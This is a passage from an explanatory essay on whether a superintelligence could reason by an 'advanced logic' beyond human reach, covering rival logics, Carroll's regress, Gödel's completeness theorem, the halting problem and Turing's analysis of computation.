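# Is There an "Advanced Logic" That Reaches Truths Humans Cannot?

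## The claim and the argument against it

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often add that such a mind could see truths that humans cannot. The popular version of this claim compares humans with animals. Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* in July 2026, described the expectation as a machine that "thinks thoughts as far past us as mine are past my dog", though he considered what had arrived so far incremental. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) thought that teaching quantum physics to a four-year-old raised by wolves would probably be easier than having a superintelligence explain some of its decisions to the smartest human. The physicist David Deutsch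 (2019) disagrees in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, where he holds that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, and that the two differ only in speed and memory.

Part of this disagreement comes from the claim itself, which leaves open what the advantage would consist in. There are at least six candidates:

- The mind might follow different rules of inference, and so take steps from premises to conclusions that human logic rejects, or refuse steps that human logic allows.
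- It might have stronger rules: every step that humans accept and others besides, such as a step that draws one conclusion from infinitely many premises at once.
- It might start from more axioms, an axiom being a statement that a system of reasoning accepts without proof.
- It might be better at search, the work of finding a proof, a hypothesis or a plan among the possible ones.
- It might have more information, meaning evidence about the world that does not follow from what the other mind already holds.
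- It might have new concepts, and so be able to state things that humans cannot even formulate.

Only the first two would be an "advanced logic" in any strict sense. A telescope gives astronomers more information, but they reason by the same rules as everyone else.

### One small puzzle

The philosopher Timothy Williamson introduces logic in *The patterns of reality* with a very easy puzzle. Maria is either at home or in the office, and she is not at home. Where is she?

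H stands for "Maria is at home" and O for "Maria is in the office". Each statement is either true or false, so there are four cases.

| H | O | First premise: H or O | Second premise: not H |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

Both premises are true only when H is false and O is true, and in that case Maria is in the office. The step is therefore a valid inference, meaning that its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. Any two statements could replace H and O, because the validity depends on "or" and "not". Williamson gives an invalid argument that looks just as respectable: all politicians are criminals, some criminals are liars, so some politicians are liars. The lying criminals might all be burglars who hold no office, and one possible case where the premises are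 true and the conclusion is false is enough to make a step invalid.

A three-line proof gives the answer more quickly than the table. The first two lines are the premises, "H or O" and "not H". The third is "O", which follows by the rule that an "or" statement and the negation of one half together imply the other half. A proof is a finite list in which every line is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules that allows every proof to be checked mechanically. The puzzle needs one rule and no axioms, because its premises are assumptions about Maria made only for this puzzle, while an axiom can be used in every proof. For example, set theory, the standard framework of mathematics, has an axiom that for any set, there is a set containing all its subsets.

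Filling in the table is an effective procedure, a method that a person with paper, or a machine, can carry out step by step without insight. In 1935–36 the mathematician Alan Turing precisely described an imaginary universal machine that can carry out any effective procedure, given enough time and memory. As Williamson recalls, "computer" then meant a person who did computations for a living, so the idea that humans can do by hand what such a machine does was there from the start.

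The puzzle also separates three things that people tend to confuse when they talk about "seeing a truth". What follows from the premises depends only on the premises. The conclusion that Maria is in the office follows whether or not anybody works it out.

The work needed to reach a conclusion depends on the method, even when the conclusion is the same. Two statements give a truth table of four rows, and each further statement doubles the number. A puzzle with a hundred statements has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ rows, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need some 40 trillion years to finish. But suppose the premises form a chain: the first statement is true, if the first is true then so is the second, if the second then the third, and so on to the hundredth. A person with a pencil can prove the hundredth statement in an afternoon by applying one rule ninety-nine times. The table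 has about 10²⁸ times as many rows as this proof has steps.

No reasoning from the premises could show which floor of the office Maria is on. Williamson points out that logic also doesn't settle whether the premises are true. Maria may be on a train instead. A mind with only these two premises, however powerful, would be no better able than a child to find out where she is, though a telephone call would be enough.

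### Four senses of "unavailable"

The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. It may mean that humans cannot discover a truth, cannot check it when someone else presents it, cannot understand it, or cannot do one of these things in a feasible time.

An episode from November 2026 shows that a proof can be discovered and checked before it is fully understood. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Independent mathematicians verified its steps the next day, it reports, using several proof checkers, programs that accept a formal proof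 only if every step follows the rules. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (Hindustan Times) reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out.

A trained person could check any single line of such a proof, but reading every line, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would take about 97 years. Only the time required put the full check out of reach for an unaided person. Nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, but that does not show that humans could not have found a proof.

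Understanding is the hardest of the four to define. Yampolskiy's example is a lender whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that names only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed to the decision. Listing every fact and its weight would be accurate, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. He grants that one could in principle rewrite any such network as a huge tree of "if" statements, but calls the result readable rather than understandable. Here too, a patient person could check every branch but would not grasp the whole.

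A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that computing a result has little to do with understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, the participant could probably compute a certain value of the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become too large to write down by any physical means. Understanding that value would mean fitting it into a picture of the world and being able to do further things with it. The participant also claims to understand some things without ever having computed them. If both claims are right, carrying out a procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

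Two minds differ in kind if one can reach a truth that the other could not reach with any finite amount of added time, memory and information. They differ only in degree if both can reach the same truths but need different amounts of these resources. A difference in degree can therefore be arbitrarily large in practice. A mind that needs 40 trillion years to do what another does in an afternoon still differs from it only in degree. Whether two minds differ in kind may also depend on what "reach" means. The same two minds might differ only in degree in what they can check but differ in kind in what they can understand.

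### The argument from uniform logic

The case against an advanced logic runs as follows.

1. The same valid inferences bind every mind that reasons correctly.
2. Effective rules capture those inferences, and humans with paper and time can carry out the rules.
3. So whatever follows from premises that humans hold is within human reach in principle.
4. So a superior mind's advantage must lie in its premises, its concepts or its search.

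Premise 1 rests on the definition of validity, which refers to premises, a conclusion and truth, but not to a reasoner. If "H or O" and "not H" cannot both be true while O is false, that holds for any reasoner, whether human, machine or alien. Williamson takes this view of logic in general. He writes that its laws are no more up to us than the laws of physics, and that giving the word "identity" a new meaning no more changes the laws of identity than renaming gravity would change how things fall.

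Premise 2 makes two claims. The first is that a fixed set of rules can derive every valid consequence. Its main support is the completeness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1930 for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "some", "all" and "is". The second is that humans can apply such rules. This follows almost directly from the definition of an effective procedure, which refers to what a person can do with paper.

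The step to 3 relies on a mechanical procedure. Someone writes out every string of symbols in order of length, tests whether each one is a proof from the given premises, and stops when a proof ends in the wanted conclusion. If the conclusion follows from the premises, this procedure finds a proof after finitely many steps, without requiring any insight. Williamson cautions that this may not happen in our lifetimes. The words "in principle" in the third line allow for this, so the argument does not show that humans could find every such proof in practice.

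Step 4 works by elimination. Of the six candidates, premise 1 removes different rules and premise 2 removes stronger ones. That leaves more axioms and more information (both of which count as premises), new concepts, and better search. Under this argument, a superintelligence could still know a great deal that humans do not, but the reason would not be a superior kind of valid step. There might even be a difference in kind, arising from the axioms or the concepts.

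Deutsch's argument is similar but has a stronger conclusion. He treats thinking as a search through a space of ideas rather than as deduction. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that new knowledge comes from guessing and criticizing the guesses, and that the goals of the search change as it goes on. His premises are that all thinking is a form of computation and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. He concludes that a human brain can think whatever an artificial mind can, given equal speed and memory, which technology can supply. If the argument works, it also covers concepts, since a machine forms its concepts by computing and a human could repeat the computation. This requires the further assumption that whoever repeats the computation thereby has the thought.

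### Where opponents disagree

Denying premise 1 means holding that a mind could reason correctly by rules other than ours. Williamson reports that every principle of standard logic has been rejected by some logician over the past century, on grounds that include vagueness, infinity and quantum mechanics, though he considers all the objections unsound. But most of these objections are compatible with premise 1. A logician who says that the standard rules are wrong and a rival set is right still believes in one correct logic for everybody, and doubts only that humans have been using it. To deny the premise, one has to say that correctness varies from mind to mind, or that more than one logic is correct.

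Both halves of premise 2 have opponents. Against the first half, some logicians hold that there are valid inferences that no set of effective rules captures, citing languages richer than that of first-order logic. The continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, is not an example of such an inference, though critics sometimes cite it. Standard set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute the conjecture. Since it does not follow from the standard axioms, the rules of inference have not failed by leaving it unproved. A mind that knew the answer would be ahead of us in its axioms, as step 4 allows.

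A participant in the LessWrong discussion disputes the second half of the premise, objecting that real humans are not universal machines because they lack the infinite memory and unlimited programmability that universality requires. Nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so some built-in structure may permanently constrain human thought, and finite memory also limits which theories a person can entertain. The participant notes that AI systems are finite too, though perhaps less tightly limited.

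Others accept both premises but question how much step 3 matters. Yampolskiy considers a proof too long for anyone to survey to be beyond humans in the sense that matters, even if someone with unlimited paper could work through it. People who care mainly about understanding can say the same of a proof that a human has checked line by line but cannot explain.

The last group does not dispute the argument and looks for the difference in kind among the advantages that step 4 does not rule out, especially in concepts. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that AI systems may express scientific findings in concepts that have no counterpart in ours. Philosophers use the term "cognitive closure" for a mind's supposed inability to form the concepts needed to state or grasp some truth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" suggests a similar gap. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*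 defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Deutsch rejects any such gap. A comment in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that if there were something no human could think of, no human could report it as evidence against him.

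## Could another mind follow different rules of inference?

### Beings whose thinking contradicts logic

The argument from uniform logic assumes that the same valid inferences bind every mind that reasons correctly. People doubted this long before anyone imagined a thinking machine. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991) begins with the question of whether logic limits even God. Thomas Aquinas thought that a contradiction does not describe a possible thing, so being unable to bring one about does not limit God's power. René Descartes considered this blasphemous. He held that God could have made contradictories true together, and that the only reason we cannot conceive of this is that God gave us minds of a certain sort. He compared such a possibility to a mountain, which a person can touch but cannot put their arms around. Anyone who believes in an advanced logic similarly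 claims to know that there are valid steps they cannot follow.

In the introduction to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought flatly contradict ours. He was attacking psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are generalizations about how people think. On that view, he wrote, the law of identity would mean something like "people in 1893 cannot regard an object as different from itself". The actual law is that every object is identical with itself, with no mention of people or dates. Faced with the imagined beings, a follower of psychologism could only note that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege called their case "a hitherto unknown type of madness". Anyone who thinks that logic is about truth will ask which side is right, but that question makes no sense if the laws of logic only describe how each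 side thinks.

Conant argues that the case is much harder to describe than it looks. Suppose the beings say that a certain stone is not identical with itself. If this contradicts what we say, we have already used ordinary logic to recognize the conflict, because judgments contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. If it is merely different from what we say, it disagrees with us no more than one cow's moo disagrees with another's, and we have no grounds for saying that the beings are thinking. Frege's side faces the same difficulty. To affirm that illogical thought is impossible, we have to understand what we are ruling out, and if Conant is right, there seems to be nothing to understand.

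Frege's text also supports a simpler reading, on which beings who reject our basic logical laws do think, but think badly. Cerbone (2000), in *How to Do Things with Wood*, points out that Frege saw no obstacle to imagining beings who reject the law of identity, only to supposing that they are right. *Logical Aliens* (2022), a paper in German, defends this reading, arguing that the basic laws hold independently of us, so beings whose thinking violated them would be wrong. The stricter reading has trouble with ordinary mistakes, since people contradict themselves every day and nobody concludes that they were not thinking. A bookkeeper who adds a column wrongly is still adding, at least if she accepts the correction.

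Neither reading gives the aliens an advantage. If they are mistaken, their peculiar steps will lead them to truths only by luck, and if they are not thinking, they will reach none.

### A different logic or a different subject?

Ludwig Wittgenstein complained that Frege never described what the madness would be like, and he invented many examples of his own. In the best known, people stack timber in piles of varying height and sell it by the area of ground each pile covers. They justify this by saying that whoever buys more timber must pay more. Eight cubic metres of timber cover four square metres when stacked two metres high and eight when stacked one metre high, so spreading out the pile doubles its price. Wittgenstein imagined showing this to the sellers. They might see their mistake, or they might reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. In that case, he concluded, they do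 not mean the same by "a lot of wood" as we do.

Cerbone concludes that we have failed to understand the sellers and cannot yet accuse them of an error. If their word were "plonk" instead of "more", nobody would assume that "plonk wood" meant a larger quantity; it might mean wood that is more valuable, perhaps for religious or aesthetic reasons. According to Riegelnik in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, the philosopher Barry Stroud goes further and thinks the sellers become less intelligible the more of our own categories we read into their behaviour. Tripodi (2013), in *Wittgenstein*, doubts that Wittgenstein built such cases only to expose an illusion of sense, because Frege needed just one example for that and Wittgenstein gave several, including people with elastic rulers and people who draw a different conclusion from the same calculation each day.

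The wood-sellers example has a more basic weakness as evidence for a different logic. The wood-sellers reason that larger purchases cost more, that this purchase is larger, and that it therefore costs more. We would accept this inference too, and we differ from them only in what we count as "larger".

Wittgenstein thought that mathematics depends on shared human practices, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, he denied that agreement of opinion makes a calculation correct. He thought arithmetic requires agreement in action. Unless people sorted, counted and arranged things in the same way, there would be no arithmetic to be right or wrong about. If two pebbles and three pebbles sometimes made six, we would stop using pebbles to teach addition and keep 2 + 3 = 5, but if everything behaved like that, nobody would have started adding.

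The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) that a person who tries to deny a law of logic only changes the subject, because the words shift in meaning. On his view, if a translator reports that a people sincerely assert statements of the form "P and not P", the translator has probably mistranslated "and" or "not". One objection comes from disagreements among experts. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published a purported counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Most logicians think he was wrong, but as Williamson has argued, it would be absurd to say that McGee does not understand the English word "if". People can apparently dispute a rule while meaning the same thing by its words.

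Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we have no grounds for calling something a language if we could not translate any of it. Translation requires us to treat the speakers as mostly consistent and mostly right, so we could never find that their whole way of thinking was alien to ours. The usual objection is that this confuses what interpreters can recognize with what exists. A two-year-old cannot translate a chemistry textbook, but the textbook still has a meaning. The objection is good, but it concerns concepts rather than rules of inference, since the textbook's "and" and "not" are the same as the child's.

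### Why a rule cannot be one more premise

It may seem that a mind could acquire a new logic simply by learning new facts about what follows from what. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, showed in 1895 why this does not work. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. His premises are from geometry, but the puzzle about Maria works equally well:

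1. Maria is at home or in the office.
2. Maria is not at home.

The Tortoise accepts both premises but refuses to conclude that Maria is in the office. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if 1 and 2 are true, then Maria is in the office. The Tortoise accepts it and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, that if 1, 2 and 3 are true, then Maria is in the office. However many premises Achilles adds this way, the Tortoise can accept them all without drawing the conclusion.

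The Tortoise lacks a rule, and a rule is something a reasoner does with premises. This is why a formal system needs rules but not axioms. Conant notes that Frege wrote his rules of inference in ordinary prose because they form the basis of his symbolic system and cannot be statements within it. In 1936, Quine used Carroll's regress to argue against the idea that logic is true by convention. A community cannot create all its logic by agreement, because its members would need logic to work out what the agreement implies in each case.

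Saul Kripke drew a related conclusion in lectures in the 1970s. Someone who had never inferred an instance from a general statement could not learn to do so from the advice "every general statement implies its instances", because applying that advice to a case already requires the same kind of inference. Humans do have these basic rules, and with them a person can follow any other effective rule as a written instruction, even one they consider invalid. Logicians do this whenever they study a rival logic, so we could also follow an alien's rules if those rules were effective.

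### Three rival logics

Humans have already built logics that differ from classical logic, the standard one. If different rules could lead a reasoner to new truths, these logics are the obvious place to look for examples.

Intuitionistic logic grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Intuitionists accept "P or Q" only when they have a proof of one half or a method for finding one, so they do not accept "P or not P" for every P. This leads them to reject some classical proofs, such as a well-known one that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, the claim holds. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so the claim holds again. Classical mathematicians accept this proof, although it does not identify which case is true. Intuitionists ask for a specific example, and there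 is one, because √2 and the base-2 logarithm of 9 are both irrational, and raising the first to the power of the second gives exactly 3.

Every step that is valid in intuitionistic logic is also valid in classical logic, so the intuitionistic rules alone lead to no additional conclusions. Their advantage is that a proof that something exists contains a method for finding it. Brouwer proved theorems that classical mathematicians reject, but he did so by adding assumptions about infinite sequences that would lead to contradictions under the classical rules. For example, he proved that every function defined on all the real numbers from 0 to 1 is continuous. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint would not be a counterexample for Brouwer, because he would deny that it has a value everywhere. We cannot always determine on which side of the midpoint a number lies.

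In paraconsistent logics, unlike in classical logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. Classically, "Maria is at home" implies "Maria is at home or the moon is made of cheese". If we add "Maria is not at home", the rule from the puzzle lets us conclude that the moon is made of cheese. The philosopher Graham Priest blocks this by allowing some statements to be both true and false. If H is both and O is simply false, then "not H" and "H or O" are each at least true, so the puzzle's premises are true but its conclusion is not. Priest's main example of a statement that is both true and false is "this sentence is false". He has no objection to using the rule for people like Maria, who are never both at home and not at home.

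Priest's rules again permit fewer steps than the classical ones. But if he is right, some contradictions are true, and classical logicians are missing those truths because they restrict premises that he accepts, for example that any sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. His weaker rules make these premises safe to accept. The truths would not be beyond humans, since Priest can state them.

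Quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed in 1936, drops the distributive law. This law lets us infer "(P and Q) or (P and R)" from "P and (Q or R)". If an electron's spin points up along a vertical axis, then in quantum logic it is true that the spin is up and that it is left or right along a horizontal axis. But "up and left" and "up and right" are both false, because no electron has a definite spin along both axes.

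In 1968 Hilary Putnam argued that physics had shown the distributive law to be false, just as it had shown that Euclid's geometry is false of space. Conant quotes Putnam's comparison to a traveller who returns to the starting point by always going straight ahead, which people found inconceivable until cosmology gave them reason to think it possible. Critics replied that physicists use classical logic for all the mathematics of quantum theory, and that giving up the law did not explain what happens in a measurement. Putnam eventually abandoned the proposal. Even if he had been right, we would only have learned that some steps we trusted were invalid, since quantum logic allows no steps that classical logic doesn't.

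So each of the three logics permits fewer inferences than classical logic. Two of them allow premises that would lead to absurdities in classical logic, and any new truths would come from those premises.

### Can more than one logic be correct?

J. C. Beall and Greg Restall, in *Logical Pluralism* (2006), argue that several of these logics are correct at once. They say an inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, but "case" has more than one good meaning. If a case is a complete possible world, the definition gives classical logic. If it is a stage in the construction of a proof, at which some questions are still open, the definition gives intuitionistic logic. If it is a situation that can be incomplete or even inconsistent, the definition gives a paraconsistent logic. On their view, the step about Maria is valid in one sense and invalid in another,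 and both answers are correct.

Priest and Stephen Read have raised the obvious objection to pluralism. Suppose I know that some premises are true, and a conclusion follows from them in one correct logic but not in another. I should believe the conclusion, because a correct logic never leads from truths to a falsehood. The fact that the conclusion doesn't follow in the weaker logic gives me no reason to withhold belief, so only the stronger logic matters for deciding what to believe. A pluralist can answer that people also want other things from a proof, such as a method for finding an example. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the premise about uniform logic. On Beall and Restall's view, validity varies with the meaning of "case", and two minds that fix the same meaning get the same answer.

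Humans may also have been using the wrong logic. Quine suggested in 1951 that any statement can be revised, including the laws of logic. Williamson thinks we should choose a logic much as scientists choose a theory, by comparing how simple and strong each one is and how well it fits what we know. He concludes that classical logic is the best choice, partly because a weaker logic would damage mathematics and every science that uses it. Priest recommends a similar method but concludes that another logic does better. A superintelligence might be much better at this comparison than either of them, but if it found that classical logic was wrong, humans could learn the corrected rules.

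### Why classical logic has no room for more steps

The rival logics all remove steps, but a mind might instead try to add some. In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", a tautology is a statement that is true on every row of its truth table. A schema is a pattern in which any statements may replace the letters. Emil Post showed in 1921 that adding a schema that is not a tautology to classical propositional logic makes it inconsistent.

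The tempting pattern "if A implies B, then B implies A" fails when A is false and B is true. This is always the case if A is "Maria is at home and not at home", which is always false, and B is "Maria is at home or not at home", which is always true.

1. A implies B. This is a tautology, because A is never true.
2. B implies A, by the new schema and line 1.
3. B, which is a tautology.
4. A, by lines 2 and 3.

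Maria is now both at home and not at home, and every statement follows from this contradiction. The same method works for any pattern that is false on some row of its truth table. We replace each letter that is true on that row with a tautology and each letter that is false with a contradiction. The method also works for invalid rules, which have a row where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The same replacement turns the premises into tautologies and the conclusion into a contradiction.

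Post's result applies only to patterns that are supposed to hold for all statements, so anyone can still consistently add a single premise, such as that Maria is at home. The result also does not extend to first-order logic, which has "some" and "all". There, the schema "if something is F, then everything is F" is invalid, but adding it causes no contradiction, because it would be true in a universe that contained exactly one thing. Somebody who added it would again be adding a premise, this time about the size of the universe. Richer languages, such as second-order logic, are a separate problem.

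### Recovering classical results with fewer rules

Minds that reasoned by different rules might still have access to each other's results. In 1929 Valery Glivenko proved that a statement is provable in classical propositional logic exactly when its double negation is provable in intuitionistic logic. For example, an intuitionist can prove the double negation of "P or not P". Suppose "P or not P" were false. Then P could not be true, since that would make "P or not P" true. So P is false. But that also makes "P or not P" true, which contradicts the supposition. The intuitionist can conclude that "P or not P" is not false, but cannot conclude from this that P is true or false.

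Glivenko's theorem does not cover statements with "some" or "all". In 1933, Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a translation that does, and it changes only three kinds of statement.

| Classical statement | Translation |
|---|---|
| A basic statement P | Not not P |
| A or B | Not both: not A, and not B |
| Something is F | Not everything fails to be F |

The translation leaves "and", "not", "if" and "all" as they are. A statement has a classical proof exactly when its translation has an intuitionistic one, and this remains true when the standard axioms of arithmetic are added. An intuitionist can therefore follow every classical proof in arithmetic line by line by translating it. It also follows that if intuitionistic arithmetic is consistent, adding the classical steps cannot make it inconsistent.

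From the translated theorem, the intuitionist learns that not every number lacks some property, but may not learn which number has it. The translation also does not automatically work for every theory. With some strong axioms, such as versions of the axiom of choice, the translated axiom may not follow from the intuitionistic one.

### Diagrams and alien minds

A mind might also use familiar rules in an unfamiliar format. In *Diagrams and alien ways of thinking*, Champagne sees no reason to assume that extraterrestrials would reason in anything like sentences. He recommends the Existential Graphs of the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, a system in which people reason by changing a drawing.

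In the simplest version, writing a statement on a sheet of paper asserts it, writing two statements side by side asserts both, and drawing an oval around something denies it. "H or O" is drawn as a large oval containing two small ones, one around H and the other around O, which denies that H and O are both false. "Not H" is another small oval around H, outside the large one. Peirce's rules allow a person to erase anything inside an oval if a copy of it stands outside. This removes the small oval with H from the large one, leaving O inside two ovals with nothing else between them. Another rule allows the person to erase both ovals. O is now on the sheet with no oval around it, so Maria is in the office.

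Working with the graphs is very different from writing out a three-line proof, but their simplest version allows exactly the inferences of classical propositional logic. Champagne himself says that the patterns of valid deduction presumably hold everywhere in the universe. A good format may still make a conclusion much easier to notice. For example, a person can see on a timeline drawn to scale that one reign lasted twice as long as another.

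In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected aliens to share much more than logic with us. He gave two reasons. Every intelligence has limited space, time and materials, so it will need ways to represent objects, causes and goals. And some ideas are so much simpler than anything else with similar uses that any evolving mind will find them first.

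His evidence for the second reason came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They wrote down the simplest possible Turing machines one after another and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. Every machine that did anything interesting repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky saw this as the beginning of counting.

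He also argued that nobody can make a slightly different arithmetic. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and once the system is consistent, we have only renamed the old numbers. If we instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 equals 0, and 4 + 5 is 3. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but it is useless for counting objects.

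Minsky called his own arguments very weak. The experiment covered a few thousand machines in one notation, and which machines count as simple depends partly on the notation. He also thought the argument might apply only to fairly early stages of a mind's development, when the mind is still concerned with surviving and controlling its surroundings. Aliens who had gone far beyond that might care about things we could not understand, though he hoped we could still talk with them about how they keep track of space and time.

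## How far a fixed set of rules can reach

Premise 2 of the argument from uniform logic is that effective rules capture the valid inferences and that people can carry out those rules. The puzzle about Maria is an easy case because a truth table has finitely many rows, so a person with enough paper can always find out whether a conclusion follows. But most reasoning in mathematics and science also uses "all" and "some", and no truth table covers every case of such reasoning.

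### Every first-order consequence has a proof

In first-order logic, a case is a structure, which consists of a collection of objects and a specification of which objects have which properties and relations. The statement "everyone trusts somebody" can be evaluated in structures with three people, three million or infinitely many. A conclusion follows from premises if it is true in every structure where the premises are all true. Nobody can check the structures one by one, because there are infinitely many and many are themselves infinite.

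Gödel's completeness theorem shows that a small, fixed set of rules is enough for first-order logic. Whenever a conclusion follows from premises, there is a finite proof of it from those premises that uses only these rules.

A later proof of the theorem makes it less surprising. We try to build a structure in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. We add a new object whenever a "some" statement requires one, and we apply each "all" statement to every object we have. Where an "or" statement leaves a choice, we follow both branches. If every branch reaches a contradiction, this happens after finitely many steps, and we can turn the record of the failed attempt into a proof of the conclusion from the premises. If some branch never reaches a contradiction, it describes such a structure, so the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

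The blind listing of possible proofs behind step 3 will therefore eventually reach a proof of any first-order consequence. No mind, however advanced, can validly draw a first-order conclusion that has no proof humans could check line by line. This result applies widely, because first-order logic with the axioms of set theory is enough to express most of modern mathematics, as Väänänen and Westerståhl note in *In Memoriam*, an obituary of the Swedish logician Per Lindström.

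### Knowing when to stop looking

Trouble starts when a conclusion does not follow. Consider two premises about an organization:

1. Everyone is outranked by somebody.
2. If A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C.

In an organization with finitely many people, the premises imply that somebody outranks themselves. If you start with any employee and keep moving to someone who outranks the previous person, somebody eventually comes up a second time, and by premise 2 that person outranks themselves. But suppose there are infinitely many employees, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a higher number always outranks a lower one. Then both premises are true and nobody outranks themselves, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone.

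Someone who lists proofs will never find one here, and will never learn from the list that none exists. Searching all finite organizations for a counterexample is just as hopeless. The idea of numbering the employees settles the question at once, but no procedure can replace such ideas in every case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this independently in 1936.

The usual modern explanation uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program with a given input will ever stop. For example, a program could test the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, so the program runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. In 2014 Tomás Oliveira e Silva and two co-authors reported that they had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but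 checking finitely many numbers cannot prove the conjecture.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. When D is given its own text, it stops exactly if it doesn't stop. This is impossible, so H can't exist.

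This carries over to logic because, for any program, we can write first-order premises that imply "this program stops" exactly when the program does stop. A procedure that always recognized when a conclusion does not follow from its premises would therefore solve the halting problem.

None of this puts any particular program beyond human understanding. The simplest Turing machines use two symbols and start on an empty tape. Among those with four internal states that eventually stop, the longest-running takes 107 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration proved, with the help of a proof checker, that the corresponding number for five states is 47,176,870, so any five-state machine still running after that many steps will never stop. If we had the whole sequence of these numbers, we would always know how long to run a machine before concluding that it will never stop. But no program can compute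 the whole sequence, and people may need new ideas for each further number.

Premise 2 is consistent with this result because it requires only that every valid consequence has a proof, not that there is a method for recognizing every statement that does not follow. A superintelligence running on an ordinary computer would also lack such a method.

### The clerk behind Turing's machine

To prove that no effective procedure exists for some task, Turing needed an exact definition of an effective procedure. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), he based one on what a human clerk does when calculating.

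The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, like a child doing sums. Turing argued that a long strip of squares would work as well as a page. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too similar to tell apart. For similar reasons, Turing allowed the clerk only finitely many states of mind. The clerk also sees only a few squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether two rows of about sixteen nines have the same length, so people tick the digits off one at a time. In a single step, the clerk can change a symbol, look at a nearby square, or enter another state of mind.

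Turing also gave a version that does not mention states of mind. Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013) quotes the passage, in which a clerk does one step at a time and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the tape together determine everything that happens next, so a different person could take over after every step. A Turing machine works the same way, with its internal state in place of the note.

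The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective procedure. Nobody can strictly prove it, because "effective" is an informal notion. Apart from Turing's analysis, the main evidence is that definitions by Church and others cover exactly the same functions as Turing's, although they look very different.

Premise 2 needs only the converse, that a human can carry out whatever a Turing machine can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, this is easy to establish, because a machine's program is a list of instructions that a person can follow without insight or ingenuity. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described a universal machine with only 22 instructions. A person who followed them could carry out any effective procedure, given a written description of the procedure and enough paper.

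This idealized clerk has unlimited time and paper and never makes a mistake. A real clerk who slips once in 10,000 steps will make about a hundred mistakes in a million steps, and any of them may ruin the result. But if three clerks do every step independently and go with the majority, an error requires at least two of them to slip at the same step, and the chance that this happens anywhere in a million steps is only about 3%. People can therefore become more accurate by doing extra work. They still have limited time and paper, but computers also have limited time and storage.

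The clerk in Turing's analysis handles one symbol at a time, while a computer can change billions at once. In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, analysed machines with many parts working in parallel. He proved that such machines compute nothing a Turing machine cannot, assuming that the parts cannot be arbitrarily small and that signals travel at a limited speed. Szabo's *Human and Machine Computation* describes how Wilfried Sieg later used a single set of axioms to cover both human and machine computation.

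### A language with "all properties"

The completeness theorem applies to first-order logic, in which "all" refers to all objects. In second-order logic, "all" can also refer to all properties of those objects, so we can state the principle of induction in one sentence: for every property, if 0 has it, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it.

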